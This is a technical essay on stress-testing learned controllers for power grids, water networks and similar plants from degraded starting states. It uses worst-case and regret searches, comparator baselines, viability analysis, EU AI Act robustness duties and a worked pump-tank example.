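A controller can have a high average return and still never recover from some starts. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for such starts in two standard benchmarks: holding a pendulum upright, and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They call a run a persistent solution if the system stays away from its target for the entire episode. They used an evolutionary search to look for the starts with the largest total penalty, then confirmed with computer-assisted proofs that many of the bad runs were real and not products of rounding error.

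On the pendulum, a deep network had an average return of −149 over episodes of 200 steps. One-line formulas fitted to the network's choices did somewhat worse, averaging −165 and −207. But the search found a start from which one of these formulas scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, the same as a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout. The worst result found for the deep network in the same simulator was −426.4.

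Cyranka and colleagues also changed the simulator's numerical method and time step, which are part of the plant model rather than the starting state. The deep networks again lost much less performance than the formulas, although they had some bad solutions. These are toy problems, and the finding may not carry over to decision trees on a grid. It is still a reason to search again for failing starts after replacing a network with a simpler controller, even if the simpler one performs better on average, as Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree did.

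A plant can get stuck in a similar way. A water controller might keep a tank just above empty for days, or a grid controller might leave a line slightly overloaded in a simulator whose relays tolerate it. Neither run ends in a collapse, so the definition of failure should include a time limit for returning to normal.

### Searching for the largest avoidable loss

A search for low returns drifts towards starts from which nothing could work. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search instead for high regret, the gap between the learned controller and the best of several established rules under the same conditions. In a lightly adapted notation, the search maximises

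$$\hat R(e)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}J(\pi';e)-J(\pi;e),$$

where $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $J$ is the expected return, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $\Pi$ is the set of rules. The best possible controller does at least as well as the best rule, so $\hat R$ can understate the avoidable loss but not overstate it, apart from sampling error.

One study tested three learned controllers for communication networks. Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers. A separate learned policy chose the network conditions step by step, within limits the tester sets to keep them realistic. These conditions were disturbances during the run, and the study did not vary the starting state.

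The search found conditions in which Sage lost 63.8% of the achievable performance, compared with 1.7% under normal conditions, and Park lost 43.5%, compared with 0.3%. In one example, the network had plenty of capacity but occasionally lost data. Sage slowed down sharply whenever data was lost, and its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a widely used conventional rule. These figures show how badly the controllers can perform, but because they come from a search for bad conditions, they don't measure how often such failures occur.

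Random sampling was the best alternative to the new method for two of the three controllers, ahead of several purpose-built search methods. For Sage, the new method found a gap only 1.6 times as large as the one random sampling found. As in the fuzzing replication, a tester needs to try random starts with the same budget to know whether a more elaborate search is worth using.

The method is easy to adapt to starting states by replacing $e$ with the start and fixing the demand and disturbances. In an invented example, a learned pump controller serves 40% of demand from start A, and the best rule serves 41%. From start B, the controller serves 80% and the rule serves 99%. A search for low returns selects A, where the best rule does little better, while a search for high regret selects B. Low regret doesn't prove that a failure was unavoidable, because all the rules may share a weakness. Determining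 whether it was unavoidable takes a separate analysis.

Hè and colleagues also used the failures to repair the controllers. They compared each controller's actions with those of the rule that outperformed it, then extracted simple corrections that apply only in risky states. The first round removed 79% to 85% of the gap. Retraining Sage on the difficult conditions worked less well and reduced its performance under normal ones. After each round they searched for failures again using the corrected controller, because the worst failures can hide milder ones. A plant developer should do the same and then measure the failure rate on new random starts, since a controller repaired for a list of known failures will do well on that list.

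### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies some infrastructure controllers as high-risk. Annex III covers AI intended for use as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

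Some learned controllers may not fall under this definition. Recital 55, which guides the interpretation of the Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A controller that intervenes to relieve overloads seems to fit. A controller that runs every pump all day is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people but the network can't function unless something runs the pumps.

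Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in themselves or their environment, and backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

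The Act sets no maximum failure rate and does not mention starting states. Developers of this category of system generally assess compliance themselves. One reasonable way to meet the testing duty would be to set a threshold for the weighted failure rate before testing and compare the upper confidence bound with it. The instructions for use would then list failing starts found by search as known circumstances in which the controller may fail.

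These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as lifts.

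## Telling a brittle controller from a start that no controller could survive

Testing produces a list of starts from which the learned controller failed, but some of them may have been impossible for any controller to survive. A tester can sort them by running other controllers from the same starts. If those also fail, the tester can try to prove that no controller could have succeeded.

### What makes a start recoverable

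Let $N$ be the set of states in which every quantity is within its normal limits. Let $E$ be the larger set in which the plant hasn't failed, although a line may be overloaded or a tank low. A start $s_0$ is recoverable if some sequence of permitted actions gives

$$s_t\in E\ \text{ for } 0\le t<k,\qquad s_t\in N\ \text{ for } k\le t\le T,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps allowed for the return to normal and $T$ is the end of the test.

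Control theorists study a close relative called the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps a system within its limits forever. *VBOC* (2023), a study of robot arms, defines it for a system that moves in steps. In the notation used here it is

$$V=\{s_0\in N:\ \text{some } a_0,a_1,\dots \text{ give } s_t\in N \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

A grid with an overloaded line is outside $N$, so it is outside the kernel even if one switching action would fix it. The capture basin covers such cases. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) defines it as the set of states that a controller can steer to a target in finite time without breaking the constraints. A recoverable start is roughly a member of the capture basin with $E$ as the constraints and $V$ as the target, except that a test sets a deadline.

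Suppose the earlier tank has one broken pump, which a crew will repair in eight hours, and the level must stay above 0.5 m. With the working pump on throughout, the level falls by 2 m in that time, so a start at 3 m is recoverable but a start at 2 m is not. If the controller may also restrict the town's supply to 250 m³ an hour, the level falls by only 1 m, and the start at 2 m is recoverable too. A tester therefore has to state the permitted actions and the assumed repair time along with the verdict.

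### What a comparator can prove

When a comparator survives using only permitted actions, its recorded actions prove that the start is recoverable, at least for that plant model and those disturbances.

When a comparator fails, it rules out only the sequence of actions it tried, so three failed comparators leave almost every possible sequence untested. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 203 distinct switching actions on a 14-substation grid, which gives 41,209 sequences of two actions, 8.4 million of three and about 10<sup>23</sup> of ten.

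A comparator's name can suggest a more thorough search than it performs. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, compare their controller with a "greedy oracle" that simulates every candidate action one step ahead. The oracle completed all five test weeks on a 14-substation grid, but it would still miss a remedy whose first switching action briefly makes the overload worse. Their 36-substation grid has 66,978 actions, so looking two steps ahead would mean simulating about 4.5 billion pairs.

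### Proving that a start is hopeless

*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes how to enclose the viability kernel between an inner and an outer approximation. Any set of states in which a controller can always remain lies inside the kernel. The set of states from which some control sequence lasts at least $k$ steps contains the kernel. So if every control sequence from a given start fails within $k$ steps, no controller could survive from that start.

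For small systems, researchers can compute the whole viability kernel. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) does so for a lake polluted by farms and identifies states from which even the most severe control cannot keep both the lake and the farms within their limits. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that computing the kernel is not easy in general. A grid has thousands of variables, so the tester usually has to check one start at a time.

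Exhaustive search is practical when failure comes quickly. At 1,000 power-flow solutions a second, trying every three-step sequence of actions on the 14-substation grid takes about 2.3 hours. If any sequence leaves the grid still running after three steps, the search hasn't settled whether a controller could survive from that start.

A bound can settle slower cases. Consider an area of the grid with demand $D$, local generators that can supply at most $G_{\max}$, and a set $C$ of lines that still connect it to the rest. If $F_\ell$ is the most power that line $\ell$ can carry within its rating, then

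$$D>G_{\max}+\sum_{\ell\in C}F_\ell$$

means that some line stays overloaded whatever the controller switches. In an invented example, an area draws 200 MW, generates at most 40 MW and has three 70 MW lines. After losing one line, it can obtain at most 180 MW. If demand stays at 200 MW for longer than the protection tolerates an overload, a controller that can only switch connections must fail. One that may disconnect 20 MW of customers might not.

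### Running the comparators

1. At the takeover, make one copy of the simulator for each controller.
2. Write out the future demand, outages and repairs before any run. Reusing a random seed is not enough, because one controller's action may trigger an extra random draw and change every later event. Rules that cancel an outage when its target line is already open also break the match.
3. Run no action, the operators' usual rule, and an optimiser or tree search, all with the same permitted actions.
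4. Record which controllers survived each start.
5. Where every controller failed, give the search more computing time and look for a bound.

Doing nothing is the easiest baseline to run, and it often gives the strongest evidence against a learned controller. If the plant would have survived untouched, the controller's actions caused the failure.

A grid tester could take the fixed rule from *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023). The rule waits until a line reaches 90% of its limit, then simulates a short list of switching actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak loading. It averaged 48.90 points over 30 random seeds, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every scenario scores 80. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same list of actions averaged 49.12, a difference that could easily be chance. The two could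 still fail from different starts, and a paired test would show whether they do.

Tree search simulates branching sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising branches. Zetto and colleagues tested a tree-search controller modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. In four-week scenarios, its best version survived 98.4% of the available time on average, compared with 10.5% for taking no action. The controller is therefore a promising comparator for the 14-substation grid, although they did not test it from degraded starts.

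Its baseline version runs at most 250 simulations per decision, barely more than the number of actions, but a tester working offline can run many more for each failing start. The list of actions also has to be complete, because even an exhaustive search of a shortened list cannot prove that no controller could survive a start. When Zetto and colleagues cut the list from 203 actions to 82, the controller did worse, and they suggest that the cut removed unusual configurations needed in extreme congestion.

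### Reading the paired outcomes

The table gives invented results for 1,000 degraded starts. Each row counts the starts by the simplest comparator that survived them.

| Simplest comparator to survive | Learned controller failed | Learned controller survived |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 14 | 610 |
| Fixed rule | 41 | 190 |
| Tree search | 27 | 60 |
| None | 38 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 880 |

At least 82 of the 120 failures were avoidable, including 14 that taking no action would have avoided. Some of the other 38 may have been avoidable too. The bottom row of outcomes shows that the learned controller survived 20 of the 58 starts from which every comparator failed, so more than a third of those starts were survivable.

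Suppose a bound proves that 22 of the 38 starts are hopeless and leaves the other 16 unresolved. The controller failed from 8.5% of the recoverable starts if all 16 are hopeless, and from 10% if none are. The tester should publish both figures.

Pairing also makes the comparison with the fixed rule more precise. Suppose the rule survived 50 starts that the learned controller lost, and lost 85 that the learned controller survived. Starts where both had the same result don't help determine which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 85 to 50 would occur about 0.3% of the time. The learned controller is probably better overall, but the fixed rule would have been the right choice for 50 of the starts.

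### Comparators that know the future

An optimiser that reads the whole demand and outage record in advance has an advantage that no real controller has. Suppose a storm will bring down either line A or line B within twenty minutes, with equal probability, and there is time to prepare the grid for only one of these losses. With foresight, a comparator always prepares for the right one. Without it, no controller can do better than 50%. In general,

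$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_w[S(\pi,w)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{a}\ S(a,w)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the future, $S$ is 1 if the plant survives and 0 if it doesn't, $\pi$ is a policy without foresight and $a$ is a sequence of actions chosen with $w$ known.

Both versions of the storm are recoverable under the definition above, because some sequence works for each. But it would be unfair to call a controller brittle for failing in half of them. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) requires a single strategy to keep the system within its limits in every scenario considered, a stricter condition that the storm example doesn't meet.

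Giving an optimiser knowledge of the future is fair when existing damage determines the outcome, as with an overload that will trip a line in ten minutes. It is also fair when the controller has the same knowledge, such as a maintenance schedule. Foresight helps to prove that a start is hopeless, because if an exact optimiser fails even with it, every controller would have failed under that future.

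In other cases, the tester can replay the optimiser's actions against, say, 50 other futures from the same start. If the actions work in nearly all of them, the optimiser's success did not depend on foresight. If they don't, the tester needs to compare the learned controller with one that plans from forecasts and revises its plan as events unfold.

### How local a failure is

An avoidable failure shows brittleness only if the controller does well from similar starts. Suppose it fails with one line out at the evening peak. The tester can make 50 variants of that start by changing demand by up to 2%, shifting the time the controller takes over by up to half an hour, or changing one nearby busbar connection. The simulator recomputes each state, and the tester runs the learned controller and the comparators from all of them.

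If the learned controller fails from 3 of the 50 starts, it is brittle at those points. If it fails from 48, the tester should make larger changes to the start until the controller succeeds. If a further 3% drop in demand is enough for it to succeed, the controller is brittle near that boundary, unless the comparators begin to fail at the same boundary. If it succeeds only with the line back in service, it probably never learned to handle that outage.

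Sometimes a tester can find brittleness without a comparator. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for trained policies, applies an earlier method that looks for a case the policy solves and an easier version that it fails. In a pole-balancing task, where a smaller initial tilt is easier, the method found more than 100 faults. For a water tank, extra water makes a start easier until the tank is close to overflowing, so a controller that succeeds from 2.5 m but fails from 3 m has a fault. The method is harder to apply to grids because returning a line to service can push more current through one of its neighbours, so it doesn't always make a start easier.

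The tester can also work backwards in time from a failure. With fixed disturbances, if the state at noon was recoverable, every earlier state in the same run was too, because the controller could have repeated its actions until noon and then taken the ones that lead to recovery. A failed run can therefore change from recoverable to unrecoverable only once. The tester can narrow down when this happened by starting comparators from states saved at several points in the run.

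The last action before that crossing is the decisive mistake. In the terms of *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), it is a state-action pair that leads outside the viability kernel. It may come hours before the blackout, so a tester who examines only the final overload will miss it.

### How the choice of comparator changes the verdict

Any method that finds a permitted sequence of actions can prove that a start is recoverable. But a test of whether the learned controller is worth installing should compare it with the method operators use now, tuned as they would tune it.

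In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show how much a learned controller's advantage can depend on the controller it is compared with. They studied software that decides how many copies of an online service to run, and varied measurements and workloads, not starting states. With measurements ten seconds late, a learned controller beat a simple threshold rule by 965 cost units over 30 paired stretches of workload. When they replaced the rule with one modelled on Kubernetes, a widely used orchestration system, the advantage fell to 23 units.

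Most of the original gap came from the threshold rule, which reacted to stale data by swinging between its minimum and maximum number of copies. The Kubernetes-style rule ignores small deviations and waits before scaling down. It beat the learned controller when measurements arrived on time, and in five of eight settings when they were delayed.

The way a test treats the comparator can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, the way delayed commands were handled left the comparator doing nothing in 69% of steps, and a different method shrank the learned controller's lead by 63%. A plant test could make the same mistake by using a comparator that always starts pump 1 first. If pump 1 is broken, that rule fails at once, whereas a real operator would start pump 2 instead.

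The result also depends on how severe the test is. A learned scheduler lost to a simple static rule under a short delay and beat it under a long one. But a better comparator doesn't always reverse the result. Khilji and colleagues tested the same scheduler against a stronger one, and the learned scheduler still won in all four conditions they tried.

Grid studies have the same problem. On a 118-substation grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's controller survived 435 steps on average, nearly four times as long as a standard reinforcement-learning baseline, but a specialised engineering controller survived 718. Part of that shortfall may arise because Dogoulis and Cordy limit their controller to one switching action per intervention, while the benchmark allows several.

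### A study of 39,635 grid failures

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) examined failures on a simulated 118-substation grid with the generation mix expected in 2050. They ran three agents through 1,662 one-week scenarios with ten random seeds each. The first agent did nothing. The second, Senior, used a trained network to choose switching actions once a line passed 95% of its limit, and had added rules for reconnecting lines and undoing earlier changes.

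The third, TopoAgent, added target topologies, which *HUGO* had introduced. A topology here is the complete arrangement of busbar connections across the grid. To find targets, *HUGO* ran a rule-based agent through training scenarios, counted how long it stayed in each arrangement without needing to act, and kept the 500 most frequent. When the peak loading is between 85% and 95%, TopoAgent simulates a move to each target. If a simulated move brings the loading below 85%, TopoAgent makes the necessary changes one substation at a time.

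Each agent made 16,620 runs. The do-nothing agent failed in 99% of them, Senior in 70% and TopoAgent in 69%. Lehna and colleagues described each failure with 13 summary figures, taken one step before the run ended and some of them measured relative to its start. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into five groups and named each group after its most distinctive features.

| Cluster | Do-nothing | Senior | TopoAgent | All failures | Average substations changed |
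|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% | 39% | 5.5 |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Decreased load | 26% | 19% | 22% | 23% | 1.7 |
| Increased line flow | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 3.6 |
| Increased generation | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.9 |

They also trained a model to predict failure from the state of the grid. It separated failing from surviving runs with 87% accuracy, using states taken 5, 15 and 25 minutes before failure. Those saved states would make good starting points for the backward search described above.

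#### The line whose loss looked fatal

In 4,057 of the failures, the line between substations 21 and 22 was out or about to go out. An adversary built into the simulator often attacks this line. Lehna and colleagues say that failure is certain after this attack, because the agents can't reduce demand, the area's only generator is at substation 18, and the lines between there and substation 21 overload and trip in less than three steps. They trace the problem to a design error in the environment and suggest letting agents disconnect some customers.

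The agents had similar numbers of these failures, with 1,367 for do-nothing, 1,312 for Senior and 1,378 for TopoAgent. This is only weak evidence that skill makes no difference from such a start, because the active agents ran longer. At a steady attack rate, they would have met more attacks and, if skill made no difference, failed this way more often. Lehna and colleagues do not report how many attacks on the line each agent survived.

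The claim that failure is "certain" therefore rests on a physical argument, which is plausible. A bound on the power that can reach the area would confirm it. Until someone computes that bound, these failures belong in a separate row of the results, labelled as probably hopeless with the actions allowed.

### Are the active agents brittle away from the reference topology?

In the reference topology, every element connects to its substation's first busbar. The active agents mostly failed after moving away from it, which suggests that they perform badly in unfamiliar arrangements. This is consistent with the 2023 comparison, in which having the rule-based agent return to the reference topology in calm periods raised its average score from 41.88 to 48.90. It is also consistent with *HUGO*, in which TopoAgent had a median survival of 1,232 steps against Senior's 988, and most of the targets TopoAgent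 used were one or two substations from the reference.

None of this establishes that the agents are brittle. An agent that survives longer has more time to change the topology, and the changed-topology failures came latest, after a median of 496 steps. The active agents also avoided most of the early failures. Senior had 1,360 failures in the disconnected-lines cluster, compared with 9,225 for the do-nothing agent. A grid that would have failed early without intervention may survive longer with six substations switched and then fail for some other reason.

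The agents also switch substations mainly when the grid is under strain, so changed connections and failures would occur together even if the changes helped. Separating the effect of the changes from that of the strain requires the failure rate per stressed hour at each distance from the reference topology. If an agent spends 60% of its stressed hours with changed substations, and 60% of its failures under stress occur in those hours, that is no sign of extra danger. The published counts do not include the time spent in each arrangement.

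The cluster names are approximate too. The do-nothing agent never switches a substation, yet 1,573 of its failures fall in the changed-topology cluster. Membership evidently also depends on the other summary figures, so the 61% and 58% are not the shares of failures caused by switching.

Numerical error looks like a weak explanation for the changed-topology failures. *HUGO* notes that the power-flow solver sometimes fails when the grid is far from its original topology, but the solver ran out of iterations about as often in these failures (27%) as in those in each of the other clusters (25% to 27%).

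The success of reverting to the reference topology could mean that the agents are bad at handling other arrangements, or that those arrangements are harder for any controller. The closeness of the best targets to the reference doesn't prove much either, because *HUGO* ranks targets by how long an agent stayed in them. That agent always started from the reference, changed one substation at a time and reverted when it could, so it would have spent most of its time nearby even if better arrangements existed further away.

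### An experiment that would settle it

The missing step is to vary the starting topology and hold everything else fixed. A tester could take 700 moments from unseen scenarios, each with its own demand, generation and outages, and prepare five starts for each moment, with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 substations switched. The tester would keep only arrangements with a peak loading between 90% and 95%, because otherwise the switched grids might also be more heavily loaded. Some arrangements should come from the agents' own runs and some from random switching, with the random ones labelled as not shown to be reachable.

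Five controllers (Senior, TopoAgent, the rule-based agent, a tree search and a baseline that takes no action) would then each run for a day from every start, with the same future outages. That makes 17,500 one-day runs, far less simulated time than the original study's 49,860 runs of up to a week. With 700 starts at each distance, the experiment could usually distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 15% one, even without the extra precision from comparing controllers on the same starts and outages.

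The comparison of interest is how failures change with distance, among the starts that at least one controller survived.

| As more substations start out switched | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The active agents fail more often, and the comparators don't | The agents are brittle away from the reference topology |
| All the controllers fail more often | Switched topologies are harder to run |
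| No controller fails more often | Long runs and stressed conditions produced the original pattern |

The tester should run Senior and TopoAgent again with their reversion rule switched off. With the rule on, an agent may return to the reference topology within the first hour. A low failure rate would then show that the agent can make that return, but not that it can run the grid in a different topology.

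## A worked test of a water-network controller

A single water tank is simple enough to check by hand, so it is a good example for following a test from the choice of starting states to the verdict. Published studies of water controllers use some parts of such a test, but rarely all of them together.

### How published studies set their starts

Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained controllers that set pump speeds from pressure readings. They used two standard test networks: Anytown, with 22 nodes and one pumping station, and D-Town, with 399 nodes and five. At the start of each episode, they set the pump speeds at random and scaled total demand to between 30% and 110% of its original value. In 50 unseen scenarios, the controllers' settings scored about 99% as high as those found by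 a conventional search method in Anytown and 98% as high in D-Town.

These starting states were random but not degraded, because every pump worked. Demand stayed constant within each episode, so the study could not show whether a controller lets a tank run dry over several hours.

A worked example in the software company MathWorks' documentation, *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning*, varies the starting tank level. Three pumps supply a tank with a floor area of 40 m² and a maximum level of 7 m. The reset draws a new level and a new demand record for each episode, and the learned controller and a simple rule run from the same 30 random seeds. This is good practice, but a low start is hardly a test, because the demand record begins at midnight, when the town uses about 28 m³ an hour and the three pumps can deliver 344. Even a nearly empty tank could fill in under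 an hour. MathWorks also compares only total reward, which doesn't show how often the tank ran dry, because each step with an empty tank loses 10 points, as much as running one pump for ten steps.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) selected 330 test cases, with varied starting tank levels and demand, from the operating records of a water company with six tanks. A controller trained only to keep the tanks within their limits had 661 violations, compared with 9,493 in the historical record. But they published only totals over all the cases, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining violations came from a few very low starts or from ordinary days. The operators may also have had reasons for some of the historical violations, such as a pump under repair, that the simulation left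 out.

In another experiment in the same paper, closer to a degraded start, Patel and colleagues let the controller take over only while a simulated schedule was breaking a limit. The total distance beyond the limits fell by 22% during the takeover and by 13% afterwards, whereas controllers that ran the whole day had reduced it by about 90%. The baselines differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a controller can plausibly do less about a violation that has already begun than about one it could have prevented. When the controller was allowed to step in before the violation began, the reduction grew to 29% during the takeover but shrank to 10% afterwards, which a test that ended with the takeover would have missed.

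Other studies vary conditions during the run. In the Anytown task of Salaorni and colleagues, demand has a 60% chance of being normal, a 35% chance of being stressful and a 5% chance of being extreme. Over 20 week-long episodes, the learned controller outperformed four simple policies, including the network's default rule. That rule starts each pump when the water level in its tank falls below 5 m and stops it when the level rises above 8 m. If the test episodes followed the stated probabilities, only about one of the 20 had extreme demand. Two of the simple policies ran a single pump all week, which resembles a pump outage, but the learned controller had both pumps available. Each episode took about 73 seconds to simulate, so a test from 1,000 starts would take about 20 hours.

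In *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, "degradation" refers to wear that the controller causes, not to the condition of the plant at the start. The disturbances are changes in the required pumping power between five-minute blocks, of up to 8 MW in the normal scenario and up to 15 MW in the stress scenario. A separate sensitivity test changes the plant's parameters by scaling its efficiency losses to between 70% and 130% of their assumed values.

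The two tests give different estimates of the benefit. Under normal demand, the learned controller's wear index was 73% lower than a fixed-speed controller's in the main comparison, but only about 20% lower in the sensitivity test, which includes the unscaled model. The sensitivity test used six random seeds instead of ten, but that seems unlikely to account for the gap. Neither figure is safe to rely on until someone explains the difference.

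Islam, Yao and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, tested a learned controller on D-Town with and without a rule-based supervisor that could override it. The supervisor raised the share of time that six tanks spent within their limits from 76% to 85%, but the cost index rose by 30%. Their significance tests treat 1,008 hourly tank readings as independent observations, although they come from one week-long run per controller. Consecutive readings from the same tank are closely related, so the evidence is weaker than the tests suggest. It also doesn't cover other starting states. Islam and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and recommend longer runs and stress scenarios.

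*Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Water Distribution Systems with Large Action Spaces* applies learned pressure control to models of ten real networks and includes random pipe breaks. It reports mean pressure up to 26% better than the reference solutions. The abstract doesn't specify whether pipes were already broken when the controller took over (a degraded start) or broke later (a disturbance). A review, *Leak Management in Water Distribution Networks Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the role of deep reinforcement learning in managing leaks as still evolving.

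None of these studies reports separate results for a low tank with a pump out of service, so the example below is invented.

### The plant and the takeover

The water level in a tank with a floor area of 200 m² must stay between 1 and 5 m. The town draws 300 m³ an hour for the first two hours of the test and 150 m³ an hour after that. Two pumps can each deliver 200 m³ an hour, but pump 1 is out of service for the whole eight-hour test. The controller observes the tank level, the demand and the status of each pump. It makes a decision every 12 minutes and may start only one pump per decision, to limit the surge in electrical current.

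Treating a town's storage as one tank is a common simplification. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a real facility where four pumps fill two identical tanks, and treats the tanks as a single 16,000 m³ tank with a maximum level of 10 m. That tank has eight times the floor area of the invented tank in this test, so its level would change far more slowly. The facility runs one pump at a time except when demand is exceptionally high, so losing one might not matter on an ordinary day.

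The tester sets the tank level directly, choosing it uniformly between 1 and 5 m, and then needs a sequence of events that could have produced it. A low tank at the start of the morning peak could result from a power failure that stopped both pumps, after which pump 1 failed to restart. A failure of pump 1 alone would not explain it, because pump 2 could have met the town's pre-peak demand of 150 m³ an hour. With both pumps off, that demand lowers the level by 75 cm an hour, so a tank at 3 m when the power failed would be down to 1 m after two hours and forty minutes. Given this history, pump 2 is off but ready to start at the takeover.

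### Which starts a controller can save

The tank level $h$ follows

$$A\frac{dh}{dt}=q-D,$$

where $A$ is the floor area, $q$ is the flow from the pumps and $D$ is the demand. With pump 2 running, the tank loses 300 − 200 = 100 m³ an hour, which lowers the level by 50 cm an hour, or 1 m over the two-hour peak. Pump 2 can't deliver more than 200 m³ an hour, so no sequence of actions can do better. From any start below 2 m, the tank falls below its 1 m limit before the peak ends.

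From 2 m upwards there is a sequence that works: start pump 2 at once, leave it on for two hours, and afterwards run it whenever the level is below 4 m. After the peak the level rises by 25 cm an hour with the pump on. The boundary between unrecoverable and recoverable starts is therefore exactly 2 m, and with levels drawn uniformly the unrecoverable share is

$$U=\frac{2-1}{5-1}=25\%.$$

Suppose the learned controller fails from 30% of all starts. It must fail from every unrecoverable one, so its failure rate from recoverable starts is

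$$\frac{F-U}{1-U}=\frac{0.30-0.25}{1-0.25}\approx 6.7\%,$$

where $F$ is the overall failure rate. If the controller had survived a start at 1.8 m, the tester would know that the simulator, the reset or the calculation was wrong.

The run logs show the cause of the other failures. The controller always tries pump 1 first, as it learned to do in training episodes where both pumps worked, and starts pump 2 only at its next decision, 12 minutes later. Pump 2 would have delivered 40 m³ in that time, or 20 cm of water in the tank. The controller therefore needs a starting water level of at least 2.2 m.

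### Running the comparators

If the controller takes no action, pump 2 stays off and the tank fails from every starting state. Even from 5 m, the water level falls to 1 m in three hours and twenty minutes. The town's existing rule turns on an available pump when the level is below 3 m and turns it off above 4.5 m.

| Starting level | Share of starts | Existing rule | Learned controller | Verdict |
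|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 m | 25% | Fails | Fails | No controller could survive |
| 2 to 2.2 m | 5% | Survives | Fails | Avoidable failure |
| 2.2 to 5 m | 70% | Survives | Survives | |

The learned controller is brittle around 2.1 m, since it fails from there but succeeds from 2.3 m. The existing rule succeeds from both, so replacing it with the learned controller would make the town worse off from these starts.

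The tester could add an optimiser that allows for forecast errors. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a linear model of tank levels and plans for disturbances within a set range. On a model of the network in Randers, a Danish town, it stayed within its limits better than two other predictive controllers. In the invented example, if demand during the peak could be 10% higher or lower than forecast, the tank would lose between 70 and 130 m³ an hour with pump 2 on. A good controller could then survive from 2.3 m at any demand in this range, and no controller could survive from below 1.7 m. Between those levels the outcome depends on the demand, so the tester has to record the demand with each start.

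One hidden timer could reverse the test's conclusion about the learned controller. Suppose the real pump 2 has a protection timer that blocks it for 12 minutes after the power returns, and the reset has left this timer at zero. With the timer set correctly, no controller can start the pump before the second decision. Starts below 2.2 m then become unrecoverable, so the learned controller has no avoidable failures. The existing rule survived from 2.1 m only because of the faulty reset.

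### Retraining the controller

Weighting starts towards moderate failure rates works well here. If the developer divides the levels into eight half-metre classes, the controller fails from every start in the two classes below 2 m, from 40% of starts between 2 and 2.5 m, and from none above 2.5 m. All the focused training therefore goes to the class between 2 and 2.5 m, where the controller can learn something useful.

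The developer should also vary which pump is broken. If pump 1 is out in every degraded episode, the controller can learn to try pump 2 first without checking the pump status, and it would then fail in the same way when pump 2 is broken. The monitoring results would still look perfect if they also came only from starts with pump 1 out.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the verdict changes with the assumptions. In every row, the learned controller tries pump 1 first and wastes its first 12 minutes if that pump is broken.

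| Change | Lowest start a controller can save | Unrecoverable starts | All failures | Failures from recoverable starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 m | 25% | 30% | 6.7% |
| The controller can't see which pump is out | 2 m | 25% | 27.5% | 3.3% |
| Delivery falls with pressure | 1.88 m | 22% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Delivery falls with pressure, and the town must get its full demand | 4 m | 75% | 80% | 20% |
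| Pump 1 returns after an hour | 1.5 m | 12.5% | 17.5% | 5.7% |
| Low levels coincide with high demand | 2.5 m | 37.5% | 42.5% | 8% |

The overall failure rate ranges from 17.5% to 80%, although the controller is the same throughout.

#### The controller cannot see that the pump is out

Suppose each pump is equally likely to be the broken one, and the controller gets no status signal. The physics doesn't change, so a start at 2.1 m can still be saved by switching on the working pump at once. But the controller has to guess which pump that is, and a wrong guess wastes 12 minutes. No controller with this information can save more than half of the starts between 2 and 2.2 m.

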